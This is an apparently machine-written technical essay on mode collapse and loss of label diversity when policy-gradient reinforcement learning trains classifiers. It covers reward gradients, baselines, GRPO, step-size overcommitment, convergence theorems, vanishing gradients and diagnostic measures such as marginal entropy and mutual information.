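# Mode collapse and loss of label diversity when reinforcement learning is used for labelling and classification

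## Labelling as a reward problem and what counts as collapse

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as a species for a photograph, a topic for a news story, or "toxic" or "clean" for a comment. Engineers usually build classifiers by supervised training, in which every example comes with its correct label and each update moves the classifier towards that label. In reinforcement learning, the classifier instead picks a label, receives a reward (a number that depends on whether the label was correct), and adjusts. If the label was wrong, the classifier is not given the correct one.

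Reward training is most useful for language models that write out reasoning before they name a label. The reasoning is sampled, and ordinary gradients do not pass through a sampling step. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats reward training in such settings as a workaround for this obstacle and does not claim that expected reward is the better objective.

Classifiers trained with rewards sometimes end up using only a few of the available labels, or giving every input the same label. This is commonly called "mode collapse" or "label collapse". Researchers also use "collapse" for several other conditions, including one that is normal in a good classifier.

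### From a labelled dataset to a bandit

The formal setting is the contextual bandit, a one-step decision problem: the learner sees an input (the context), chooses one action, and receives the reward of that action only. Turning a labelled dataset into one takes very little. Take an example $(x, y)$ from a task with $K$ labels. The input $x$ becomes the context, the $K$ labels become the actions, and the reward is

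$$r(x,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each example has $K$ rewards, a single 1 and $K-1$ zeros, and the learner sees only one of them. *Contextual Bandits with Stochastic Experts* (2018) points out that the correct class stays hidden unless the learner chooses it. A reward of 0 is less informative when $K$ is larger. With two labels it identifies the correct label, but with a thousand it leaves 999 candidates.

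*Boosted Off-Policy Learning* (2022) calls the conversion standard and credits it to Beygelzimer and Langford in 2009. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to nine public datasets of 214 to 20,000 examples. For each example, the experimenters drew a label uniformly at random and revealed only that label's loss. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) applied the same method to more than 500 datasets. The conversion is useful because the experimenter, unlike the learner, knows all $K$ rewards and can calculate exactly what any other policy would have earned.

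These setups differ in how they choose labels. Random selection gives every label the same chance. *Boosted Off-Policy Learning* instead used a separate "logging" policy, fitted to a tenth of the training data, to choose them. In on-policy training, the usual arrangement for language models, the policy being trained chooses the labels, so a label it has stopped choosing also stops producing rewards.

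A policy that gives every example the same label is a valid solution to a bandit problem. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) includes two such policies among the four it evaluates and calls them "non-contextual". One always chooses label 1, and the other always chooses label 2. The expected reward of a constant policy equals the share of its label in the data, so it earns $1/K$ on a balanced dataset with $K$ labels and 0.9 on a dataset where nine in ten examples have its label.

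### The policy and the rules that train it

A softmax policy computes one score, or logit, $z_a(x)$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. The formula gives every label a probability above zero as long as the scores are finite, so a "lost" label is one whose probability has become too small to matter.

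With 0/1 reward, the expected reward on an input is simply the probability of the correct label, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls the pass rate. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, raises the average pass rate without knowing $y$. It samples a label $a$ from the policy, observes the reward $r$, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x).$$

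The number $b$ is the baseline, often a running average of past rewards. With $b=0$, a right guess makes the sampled label more likely and a wrong guess produces no update. With $b=0.5$, a right guess still makes the sampled label more likely, but a wrong guess now makes it less likely. Any baseline that does not depend on the sampled label leaves the average update unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. People choose baselines to reduce the noise around that average.

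Cross-entropy training is the ordinary supervised alternative. It needs the correct label and no sampling, and its direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Both methods train the model to increase $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Policy gradient maximises its average over the dataset, whereas cross-entropy training maximises the average of its logarithm. By the chain rule, the cross-entropy gradient on an input is the expected-reward gradient divided by the current pass rate.

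Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a relative of REINFORCE that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. For each input it draws a group of $G$ sampled answers, called rollouts, and scores each against the others:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This quantity, the advantage, replaces $(r-b)$ in the update. The full objective also clips the size of each step and penalises drift from a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question; this example uses eight for simplicity. If two of the eight rollouts give the correct label, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight earn the same reward, every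 numerator is zero and the input contributes no reward gradient (a zero-variance group).

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it favours questions on which the rollouts vary little in correctness, and that dropping it would give less weight to hard questions with only a few right answers. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, most modern policy-gradient variants reduce to REINFORCE when training is fully on-policy, but GRPO does not because of this division.

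When a language model does the labelling, a rollout contains the model's reasoning, if any, followed by the label. The probability of a label is the total probability of all the rollouts that end in it. A single softmax layer doesn't give this total, so experimenters estimate it by sampling.

### Conditions that share the name

For each photograph, a policy might put 99.9% of its probability on a single label and nearly always be right. Its per-input entropy, a measure of how undecided it is on a single input, is then close to zero. Work on reasoning models calls a fall in this number "entropy collapse". In a finished classifier the same fall is harmless, even desirable, because when exactly one label is right, the policy with the highest expected reward has zero entropy. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, similarly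 observes that falling entropy in reasoning text may just reflect a model that has become more specialised and confident.

A policy that confidently answers "cat" to every photograph is useless because its answer does not depend on the photograph, not because it is certain. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, define label collapse as the production of labels that do not depend on the query. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses "global mode collapse" to mean giving the same answer to every input. Both definitions are a little too narrow for classification, since a policy can still respond to its inputs after dropping two labels out of ten. It is more useful to define label collapse as the shrinking of the marginal label distribution, which is how often each label appears across the whole dataset, to one or a few labels when the inputs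 call for more. A spam filter that passes a hundred legitimate messages in a row has not collapsed, because those messages call for only one label.

In GRPO training, "collapse" can also mean that all the rollouts in a group give the same label. This happens when the policy is nearly certain about a single input, whether or the not the shared label is right. If the policy gives its favourite label a probability of 0.95, all eight rollouts agree on it about 66% of the time; at 0.99 the figure is 92%. Identical labels guarantee identical rewards, but with three or more labels, identical rewards don't guarantee identical labels, since eight rollouts can be wrong in different ways and all earn 0. Agreement within a group can't show whether labels have collapsed across the dataset, because a perfect classifier's rollouts also agree with each other on every input.

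Some inputs have several correct labels. A photograph may show both a dog and a ball, and a news story may belong to both "trade" and "grain". For such datasets, Bietti and colleagues assign zero loss to any label in the correct set. A policy that always outputs "dog" for the dog-and-ball photographs then gets the same reward as one that alternates between the two labels, so "ball" can disappear from the outputs for those photographs without changing the reward. This counts as damage only if the user wanted the range of valid labels rather than any one of them.

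*Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "action collapse" to mean a geometric pattern inside the neural network of a well-trained policy, not a loss of actions. The last-layer features of all states that share a best action converge to a common point, and those points, together with the weight vectors of the actions, spread out at equal and maximal angles. With $K$ actions, the cosine between the directions for any two different actions is $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1/3$ for four. Zhou and colleagues saw the pattern in a small idealised grid world and in a car-racing game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong.

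### Measures, and an example with four labels

Write $A$ for the label that the policy outputs and $X$ for the input. Averaging the policy over $N$ inputs gives the marginal label distribution, $q(a)=\frac1N\sum_i\pi(a\mid x_i)$. Three quantities follow from it, all in bits:

$$H(A)=-\sum_a q(a)\log_2 q(a),$$

$$H(A\mid X)=-\frac1N\sum_i\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\log_2\pi(a\mid x_i),$$

$$I(X;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid X).$$

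$H(A)$ is the marginal entropy, which is high when the policy uses many labels about equally often. $H(A\mid X)$ is the per-input entropy. Their difference, the mutual information, measures how much the label depends on the input. Wang and colleagues use the same identity for reasoning text.

Two more scores compare the output with the correct labels. Balanced accuracy is the fraction of each class's examples that the policy labels correctly, averaged over classes. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores. The F1 score for a class is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are its numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Both averages give rare and common classes equal weight.

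Now take a dataset with four labels, A to D, each correct for a quarter of the inputs, and five policies.

| Policy | Marginal entropy | Per-input entropy | Mutual information | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Constant (always A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.10 |
| Uniform guesser | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Right on A, B and C; says C for D | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 75% | 0.67 |
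| Swaps A with B and C with D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0.00 |

Balanced accuracy equals plain accuracy here because the classes are the same size. Per-input entropy is 0 for both the perfect policy and the constant one, so someone who watches only that number during training cannot tell the best outcome from the worst kind of collapse. Accuracy separates those two, but it is 25% for both the constant policy and the uniform guesser. Marginal entropy separates the constant policy from the guesser, but it is the same for the guesser and the perfect policy. Mutual information is above zero only when a policy's labels depend on the input, but it does not measure whether those labels are correct. In the last row, a policy with every label swapped scores the full 2 bits and gets every input wrong.

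Guo and Yuan argue that a collapsed model scores about 50% on a balanced two-label task and that this score is indistinguishable from balanced performance. This overstates the limits of accuracy, since 50% is plainly a bad score on such a task. However, a model that guesses at random scores the same, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish collapse from random guessing, and the two need different fixes.

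Wang and colleagues sort reasoning into four regimes by whether per-input entropy and mutual information are high or low. They worry most about high entropy with low mutual information, which they call template collapse: the text varies from sample to sample but is unrelated to the particular problem. The equivalent among classifiers is one that guesses labels uniformly at random. They consider low entropy with high mutual information overly deterministic, which is a fair criticism of reasoning but doesn't apply to labels. In their experiments, an estimate of mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task performance, while entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The mutual information correlation is modest and comes from agents doing multi-step tasks rather than classification, but it has the expected sign.

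Mutual information must be approximated for text, but it can be computed exactly on a given dataset for a classifier with an explicit softmax. If a language model's label comes from a single rollout per input, the estimated per-input entropy is always zero, so a policy that guesses uniformly among four labels appears to have 2 bits of mutual information. Using several rollouts per input reduces this error. Label diversity also depends on whether labels are sampled or the most probable label is always chosen. For example, a policy that gives A a probability of 0.4 and each of the other three labels 0.2 on every input has a marginal entropy of about 1.92 bits under sampling, but it outputs A for the whole dataset if the most probable label is always chosen.

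When classes are unequal, low marginal entropy does not by itself prove collapse. If 90% of examples belong to one class and 10% to another, the correct labels themselves have an entropy of only 0.47 bits. On such data the constant policy reaches 90% accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is 50% and its macro-F1 is 0.47. A better check compares how often the policy uses each label with how often that label is correct. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) does this for twenty topics of the Reuters news collection. The average gap between predicted and true rates was 10.45% for a base model and 5.54% for its instruction-tuned version, and the closer match helped to explain the tuned model's higher macro-F1. A policy can still match the true rates while giving labels to the wrong examples, as the swapped policy in the table does.

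### Counting labels as a check

The simplest of these measures is a count of how often each label appears. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows why this is useful, using language models prompted with a rubric to sort chatbot responses into four classes. These graders were not trained by reward, so the paper is evidence about the check, not about the effects of reinforcement learning. On one set of 900 responses, a grader never used a class that a reference grader had used 128 times. The two still agreed on 78.0% of the items, because one easy class made up 71.6% of the reference labels and the grader mostly got that class right. The zero count would prompt a closer look at the grader, which the agreement rate alone might not.

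A zero can also mean that the class is truly rare. To distinguish the cases, Bin Safi's rule compares graders on the same items and flags a class when another grader assigns it to at least 10% of items and the grader in question uses it at most a third as often. A revised version admits only comparison graders whose agreement with the reference exceeds the share of the most common class, and it compares against the second-highest count. This guards against one grader that overuses a class setting the threshold. In one case, a weak grader had assigned the class 435 times, so a threshold of a third of that count, 145, would have wrongly flagged a sound grader with a count of 110. The rule cannot flag classes that no grader uses for at least 10% of the items, which is a serious gap when the rare class is the one people care about. With a labelled dataset, the check is simpler because the true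 counts are available and no second grader is needed.

Label counts should start before training, because language models can favour one label heavily before they receive any reward. A skewed count at the end of training may therefore be partly inherited. Guo and Yuan tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with worked examples in the prompt. When the two label words were "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions with four or more examples. Across all word pairs, 33 of the 45 cases of collapse were towards the label that the model already preferred with no examples.

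The instructions can produce the same effect. In *MultiSoc-4D*, Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026) had four commercial language models label Bengali social media comments under rules that told them to answer "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when in doubt. The models missed 79% of hateful comments and 75% of sarcastic ones, measured against a human-calibrated reference. They often agreed with one another, mostly on the fallback labels, but their agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of about −0.001).

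A measure can reveal collapse only if the correct answers in the dataset include more than one label. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that they withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because its pairwise questions always put the correct candidate first, so a model that answered "A" every time was indistinguishable from a perfect one.

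## How the reward gradient favours labels the policy already chooses

One cause of mode collapse is present even when the policy trains on a single input. Policy gradient changes each label's logit in proportion to the probability that the policy gives that label. The logits of labels the policy often chooses therefore change quickly, while those of rare labels hardly change, even when a rare label is correct.

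### The expected update of each logit

Take one input and leave it out of the notation. Label $a$ has probability $\pi(a)$ and earns reward $r(a)$, so the policy's mean reward is $\bar r=\sum_b \pi(b)\,r(b)$. Raising one logit raises its own label's probability and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial z_a}=\pi(b)\,\bigl(\mathbb 1[a=b]-\pi(a)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbb 1[a=b]$ is 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r(b)$ and summing over $b$ gives the effect on the mean reward:

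$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_a}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\,\bar r=\pi(a)\,\bigl(r(a)-\bar r\bigr).$$

REINFORCE makes this update on average. The bracket raises a label that earns more than the policy's mean reward and lowers one that earns less, and the factor $\pi(a)$ scales the change.

With 0/1 reward and one correct label, $\bar r$ equals $p$, the probability of the correct label. The correct logit then grows at rate $p(1-p)$, and the logit of each wrong label $a$ falls at rate $\pi(a)\,p$. Cross-entropy training divides this gradient by $p$, so the rates become $1-p$ and $\pi(a)$.

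The extra factor of $p$ in the reward gradient comes from sampling. The policy draws the correct label with probability $p$, and with a baseline of zero, the correct logit moves only on those draws, by $1-p$ times the step size. Cross-entropy training moves it by the same amount at every step.

Suppose that a policy puts 90% of its probability on a wrong label A, and that the correct label, D, has only 1%.

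| Label | Probability | Reward gradient | Cross-entropy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | −0.0090 | −0.90 |
| B (wrong) | 0.07 | −0.0007 | −0.07 |
| C (wrong) | 0.02 | −0.0002 | −0.02 |
| D (correct) | 0.01 | +0.0099 | +0.99 |

The reward gradient still points in the right direction here and raises only D's logit, but it raises it a hundred times more slowly than cross-entropy does.

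If some wrong labels earn partial credit, the expected update can also favour one of them over the best label. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a bandit whose three actions earn 1, 0.7 and 0, and started some runs with logits of 0, 3 and 5 respectively. This gives the best action a probability of about 0.006 and the second-best about 0.12. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a gradient of 0.005 for the best action and 0.072 for the second-best, so the second-best logit rises about 13 times as fast. A species classifier that earns 0.7 for naming only the right genus would have the same reward structure.

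### How long a wrong answer lasts

With two labels, the delay can be calculated exactly. Let time be the step size multiplied by the number of updates, and treat it as continuous. Write $u$ for the correct logit minus the wrong one, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $dp/dt=p(1-p)\,du/dt$. The two logits move at equal speed in opposite directions, which means that $du/dt$ is $2p(1-p)$ under the reward gradient and $2(1-p)$ under cross-entropy. It follows that

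$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2\ \text{(reward)},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=2p(1-p)^2\ \text{(cross-entropy)}.$$

The time to go from a starting probability $p_0$ to one half is then

$$T_{\text{reward}}=\frac12\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)^2}=\frac12\left[-\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}+2\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2},$$

$$T_{\text{CE}}=\frac12\int_{p_0}^{1/2}\frac{dp}{p(1-p)^2}=\frac12\left[\frac1{1-p}+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]_{p_0}^{1/2}.$$

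The times below are original arithmetic from these integrals and do not come from a published experiment.

| Starting probability of the correct label | Time to 0.5, reward gradient | Time to 0.5, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 5.1 |

For small $p_0$ the reward time is roughly $1/(2p_0)$, so dividing the starting probability by ten multiplies the time by about ten. The same reduction adds only about 1.15 units under cross-entropy. Of the 54 units the reward gradient needs to go from 0.01 to 0.5, nearly 26 are needed just to reach 0.02. Once the correct label has a probability of 0.5, the two methods are about equally fast. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes 54 units under the reward gradient and 51 under cross-entropy.

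A policy can also start in this slow region without having collapsed. A new classifier with a uniform policy over a thousand labels gives the correct label a probability of 0.001. Because the wrong labels share the rest equally, raising that probability to 0.5 takes about twice as long as in the two-label case. With a thousand labels, it takes roughly 1,012 units under the reward gradient and 7.9 under cross-entropy.

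### Noise and low baselines

These calculations use the average update, but real training uses sampled labels, and one sample can move the logits very differently from the average. If the earlier policy with labels A to D draws B, which is wrong, then with a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 1, REINFORCE lowers B's logit by 0.465 and raises every other logit in proportion to that label's current probability. A's logit rises by 0.45 and D's by only 0.005. The update correctly penalises B, but it also raises the probability of A, which is wrong and already dominant, from 0.90 to 0.95, and lowers that of D, the correct label, from 0.010 to 0.007.

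Over many draws, label A still becomes less likely, because the policy draws it nine times in ten and each draw lowers its logit slightly. But if the step size is large, a few unrepresentative draws can put nearly all the probability on A before the updates average out, and the policy then draws label D even less often.

If the reward for a sampled label is above the baseline, that label becomes more likely, even if other labels would earn a higher reward. The policy is then more likely to sample it again and raise its probability further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A lower baseline makes it more common, and adding a constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the baseline by that constant.

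Their experiments mainly used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides the update by the probability of the sampled label. When label $a$ is sampled, its logit changes by $\eta\,(r(a)-b)/\pi(a)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and the other logits do not change. On average, this removes the factor $\pi(a)$ that slows learning for rare labels. With exact averages, 0/1 reward and two labels, natural policy gradient raises the probability of the rewarded label from 0.01 to 0.5 in 4.6 time units, compared with 54 for ordinary policy gradient. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes natural policy gradient as the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods.

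With sampled updates, this faster method can fail permanently. Chung and colleagues ran it fifteen times on their three-action bandit. They calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the updates, then compared a baseline 0.5 higher with one 0.5 lower. These two give the same variance, so variance can't explain a difference between their results. All fifteen runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, but some with the lower one settled on the second-best, as did some with the minimum-variance baseline. This counts against choosing a baseline only for its low variance.

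A simpler test used two actions worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1. The share of 100 runs that ended on the worthless action rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. A run can keep choosing the worthless action because every draw of it makes it more likely. If the better action starts with a probability of 0.12 and the step size is 0.1, multiplying the worthless action's probabilities over successive draws gives a chance of slightly over one in four that the better action is never drawn.

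Mei and colleagues made this argument general by defining a committal rate. Suppose the policy draws the same label at every step, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the total probability left for all the others after $t$ steps. The committal rate is, in essence, the largest power $\alpha$ for which $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$. The chance of drawing that label forever is

$$\prod_{t}(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

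which is above zero only if the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$ is finite. For ordinary softmax policy gradient, $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks like $1/t$. That sum diverges, so another label eventually comes up. For natural policy gradient, $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks exponentially, the sum is finite, and there is a real chance of never drawing another label. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm whose committal rate exceeds 1 on some suboptimal action cannot be certain to reach the best one.

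They also proved that if an algorithm commits to the best action and to some worse action at the same rate, it cannot both reach the optimum with certainty and converge faster than $1/t$. They use this trade-off to explain why practical methods often succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Running several copies and keeping the best is a reasonable response. If each copy fails 22% of the time, three independent copies all fail about 1% of the time.

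The failure proof for natural policy gradient assumes that every action earns a positive reward and that there is no baseline, so every draw makes the sampled action more likely. With clean 0/1 labels and a baseline of at least 0, drawing a wrong label never makes that label more likely. Mei and colleagues show that natural policy gradient with a baseline between the best and second-best rewards quickly reaches the optimum with probability 1. They call this an "oracle" baseline because those rewards are generally not known in advance, but the designer of a 0/1 labelling task knows they are 1 and 0. GRPO's group mean also lies between these values whenever a group contains both right and wrong labels.

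Committal behaviour is therefore a weaker explanation for collapse under clean 0/1 rewards than the bandit papers might suggest. It is a stronger explanation when wrong labels can also receive reward. If a language model gets 0.1 for any label in the requested format and the baseline is zero, each update on a well-formatted wrong label makes that label more likely.

A sensible baseline can remove the problem in other cases too. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's own expected reward can ensure that sampled natural policy gradient reaches the best policy. It suggests that this may be due more to less committal behaviour than to lower variance. However, in a four-room grid world, Chung and colleagues found that ordinary policy gradient with a higher baseline kept more entropy but earned lower returns.

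### Step size

When the policy gradient step is large, an unlucky draw gives the policy a lasting preference. Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, using a two-dimensional world with two goals, a nearby one worth 1 and a farther one worth 10. They trained REINFORCE with 800 randomly chosen step sizes between $10^{-8}$ and $10^4$, for up to 100,000 episodes each.

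Training with a step size below the best one was slower but usually found a nearly optimal policy. When the step size was above the best one, training times rose sharply and the chance of success fell, a drop that Jordan and colleagues call the cliff of overcommitment. The best step size was just below the range where runs became unreliable, or slightly inside it. Someone who tunes the step size for speed alone is therefore likely to choose one close to this cliff.

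Larger steps could also have caused failures by overshooting, as they do in supervised learning. Jordan and colleagues checked for this by recording entropy and reward throughout training. Performance sometimes dropped sharply in both successful and failed runs, but a policy could recover if its entropy remained high enough. The failed runs had low entropy and sat on a plateau. This supports loss of exploration as the main cause, although it doesn't explain every failure. Some neural-network policies failed even at small step sizes, and Jordan and colleagues leave a precise explanation to future work.

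They also saw the cliff with PPO, in the same world and in a simulated walking task. They argue that requiring every update to improve the policy would not prevent overcommitment. A policy can improve by becoming certain of any above-average action, and then it stops trying the others. For a classifier with partial credit, this would mean settling on the 0.7 label because it beats the current average. These are all movement tasks with many steps per episode, so they provide evidence about step size and exploration in general but do not show how often classifiers collapse.

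### An estimator that still moves near certainty

When a policy is almost certain of a label, REINFORCE makes only tiny changes to that label's logit. This follows from its update, which can be written for all the logits at once as

$$(R-b)\,(e_A-\pi).$$

$R$ is the reward, and $e_A$ is a list with a 1 for the sampled label $A$ and 0 for every other label. If $\pi(A)=0.999$, the logit of $A$ changes by only a thousandth of $R-b$, so even a large gap between the reward and the baseline $b$ barely changes it.

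Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, proposed leaving out the $\pi$:

$$(R-b)\,e_A.$$

The alternate estimator changes only the sampled label's logit. If the baseline exactly equals the mean reward, the average update is still $\pi(a)(r(a)-\bar r)$, as in REINFORCE, but the individual updates are very different. Suppose the policy has put probability 0.999 on a wrong label with reward 0, and the baseline is still 0.5. At a step size of 1, each draw of that label lowers its logit by 0.0005 under REINFORCE and by 0.5 under the alternate estimator.

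Garg and colleagues identify two ways in which the alternate update helps a stuck policy. If rewards are noisy, the dominant logit moves up and down until the policy samples other labels. If the baseline is too high, each draw of the dominant label lowers its logit and makes the policy more mixed. Clean 0/1 labels rule out the first effect, since a policy stuck on a wrong label gets 0 every time. Once the baseline has also fallen to 0, the alternate update vanishes too. For labelling, the benefit must therefore come mainly from a baseline that starts high and falls slowly.

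When the baseline is above every possible reward, the average update moves the policy towards a mix in which each label's probability is proportional to $1/(b-r(a))$. With two labels and a baseline of 1.5, the correct label has a probability of 0.75 in that mix. This effect weakens as the baseline becomes more accurate. A baseline below every reward pushes the policy away from the mix, so the alternate estimator can make a badly chosen baseline more harmful. Averaging over large batches reduces the random wandering but not the effect of a biased baseline.

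Garg and colleagues tested the alternate estimator in bandits and multi-step environments, including cases where the policy started out saturated. They found it much more robust to saturation than the usual estimator and describe its overall performance as better or competitive.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Softmax policy gradient also has strong guarantees in its favour. With exact gradients, a separate logit for each label and a single best label, it always reaches the best policy in the limit. Mei and colleagues quote an explicit bound: with a step size of 0.4, the shortfall from the best reward after $t$ updates is at most

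$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best label has at any point in training. With sampled updates, they show that the ordinary method still converges in probability, meaning that the chance of any given shortfall goes to zero.

Collapse affects the guarantee through the constant $c$. If the correct label starts at a probability of 0.01, the bound guarantees a shortfall of 0.5 or less only after 100,000 updates. This is far too pessimistic in the two-label case, where 54 time units at a step size of 0.4 come to about 135 exact updates. But escape does take longer when the correct label starts with a lower probability. A label's probability falls exponentially as its logit drops behind, so each additional unit of lead for a wrong label makes escape take about 2.7 times as long.

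The slowdown can be much worse when decisions follow one another. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a task with at most three actions in each state on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates to get within 0.07 of the best average value. Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that is closer to 1 when distant rewards matter more. The result holds even with exact gradients and a uniform starting policy. Its main states form a chain, and each takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, a time of 100 at one state becomes 1,000, then about 32,000, then 5.6 million.

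This proof doesn't apply to a classifier that outputs a label in one step, because it makes no later decisions. A language model that writes reasoning before its label makes many decisions in sequence, which is closer to the setting Li and colleagues studied. But they designed their task as a worst case, so their result doesn't establish that reasoning models learn at anything like this rate.

The basic guarantee also assumes that each label has its own independent logit. In most models the logits share parameters, so changing one label's score changes others. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies the simplest case, in which each action's logit is the inner product of a fixed feature vector $\phi_a$ and a shared parameter vector.

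In one example, four actions are worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. With one assignment of feature vectors, exact policy gradient reaches the best action from any starting point. If the second and third actions swap vectors, the policy gets stuck from some starting points on the action worth 8, whose region of parameter space lies among regions worth 7 and 6. Sampling noise cannot explain this failure, since the gradient is exact. The failure also has little to do with how well the features can represent the rewards, since the approximation error is about 14.2 before the swap and 14.3 after.

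*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) had linked success to whether the features could preserve the ranking of the rewards, together with a "non-domination" condition. Lin and colleagues report a counterexample showing that these two conditions are not enough for convergence from every starting point. For three actions in order of reward, they add the requirement

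$$\langle\phi_2-\phi_3,\ \phi_1-\phi_3\rangle>0.$$

Roughly, this inequality means that moving from the worst action towards the middle one must also move towards the best. Similar inequalities apply when there are more actions. When they hold, sampled policy gradient reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size.

The theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, so it does not contradict the cliff that Jordan and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues observe that with large steps the reward can oscillate or get stuck on plateaus, and their convergence rate for this case applies only after some sufficiently large number of updates. Their proofs also assume that no two actions have the same mean reward. A 0/1 labelling task with three or more labels breaks this assumption, because all wrong labels earn 0. Lin and colleagues believe their results would hold without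 it but have not proved this.

Chung and colleagues proved that ordinary policy gradient converges in probability on a two-action bandit with any fixed baseline, but they observed that a finite run with a negative baseline could still leave the policy near the wrong action. On a three-action bandit, they ran it 40 times from a uniform policy, and some runs with a low baseline failed to reach the best action in the time allowed. When they started with 48.7% of the probability on each of the two worse actions, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed.

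At a step size of 0.01, raising the correct label's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 54 time units, or about 5,400 updates on the same input. Starting from 0.001 takes about 50,600 updates. Training that passes over a dataset three times updates on each input only three times. Unless updates on other inputs also raise the correct label's probability on this one, the policy will still give the wrong answer when training stops, even though the theorem guarantees that it would eventually recover.

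## Why a collapsed policy gets little signal to recover

A policy that has settled on a wrong label for an input can recover only by learning that another label earns more reward. Policy gradient methods learn this by comparing the rewards of the labels the policy samples. If nearly all of those labels earn the same reward, the update is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

### Rewards with little spread

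Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this. Write $V(x)$ for the policy's expected reward on input $x$, and $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own samples. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.$$

$L$ is the output length in tokens (1 for a one-token label), and $\gamma$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can move the logits. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the gradient vanishes whether the policy always gets an input wrong or always gets it right.

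The proof uses a threshold $c$ to separate the outputs whose reward differs from $V(x)$ by more than $c$ from the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, these outputs have a total probability of at most $\sigma^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4L\gamma\sigma^2/c^2$ to the gradient. The remaining outputs have nearly equal rewards. Equal rewards cancel out under a softmax because raising one output's probability lowers the others'. This leaves only the differences from $V(x)$, which are at most $c$ and contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. Adding the two contributions and setting $c=\sigma^{2/3}$ gives the stated bound.

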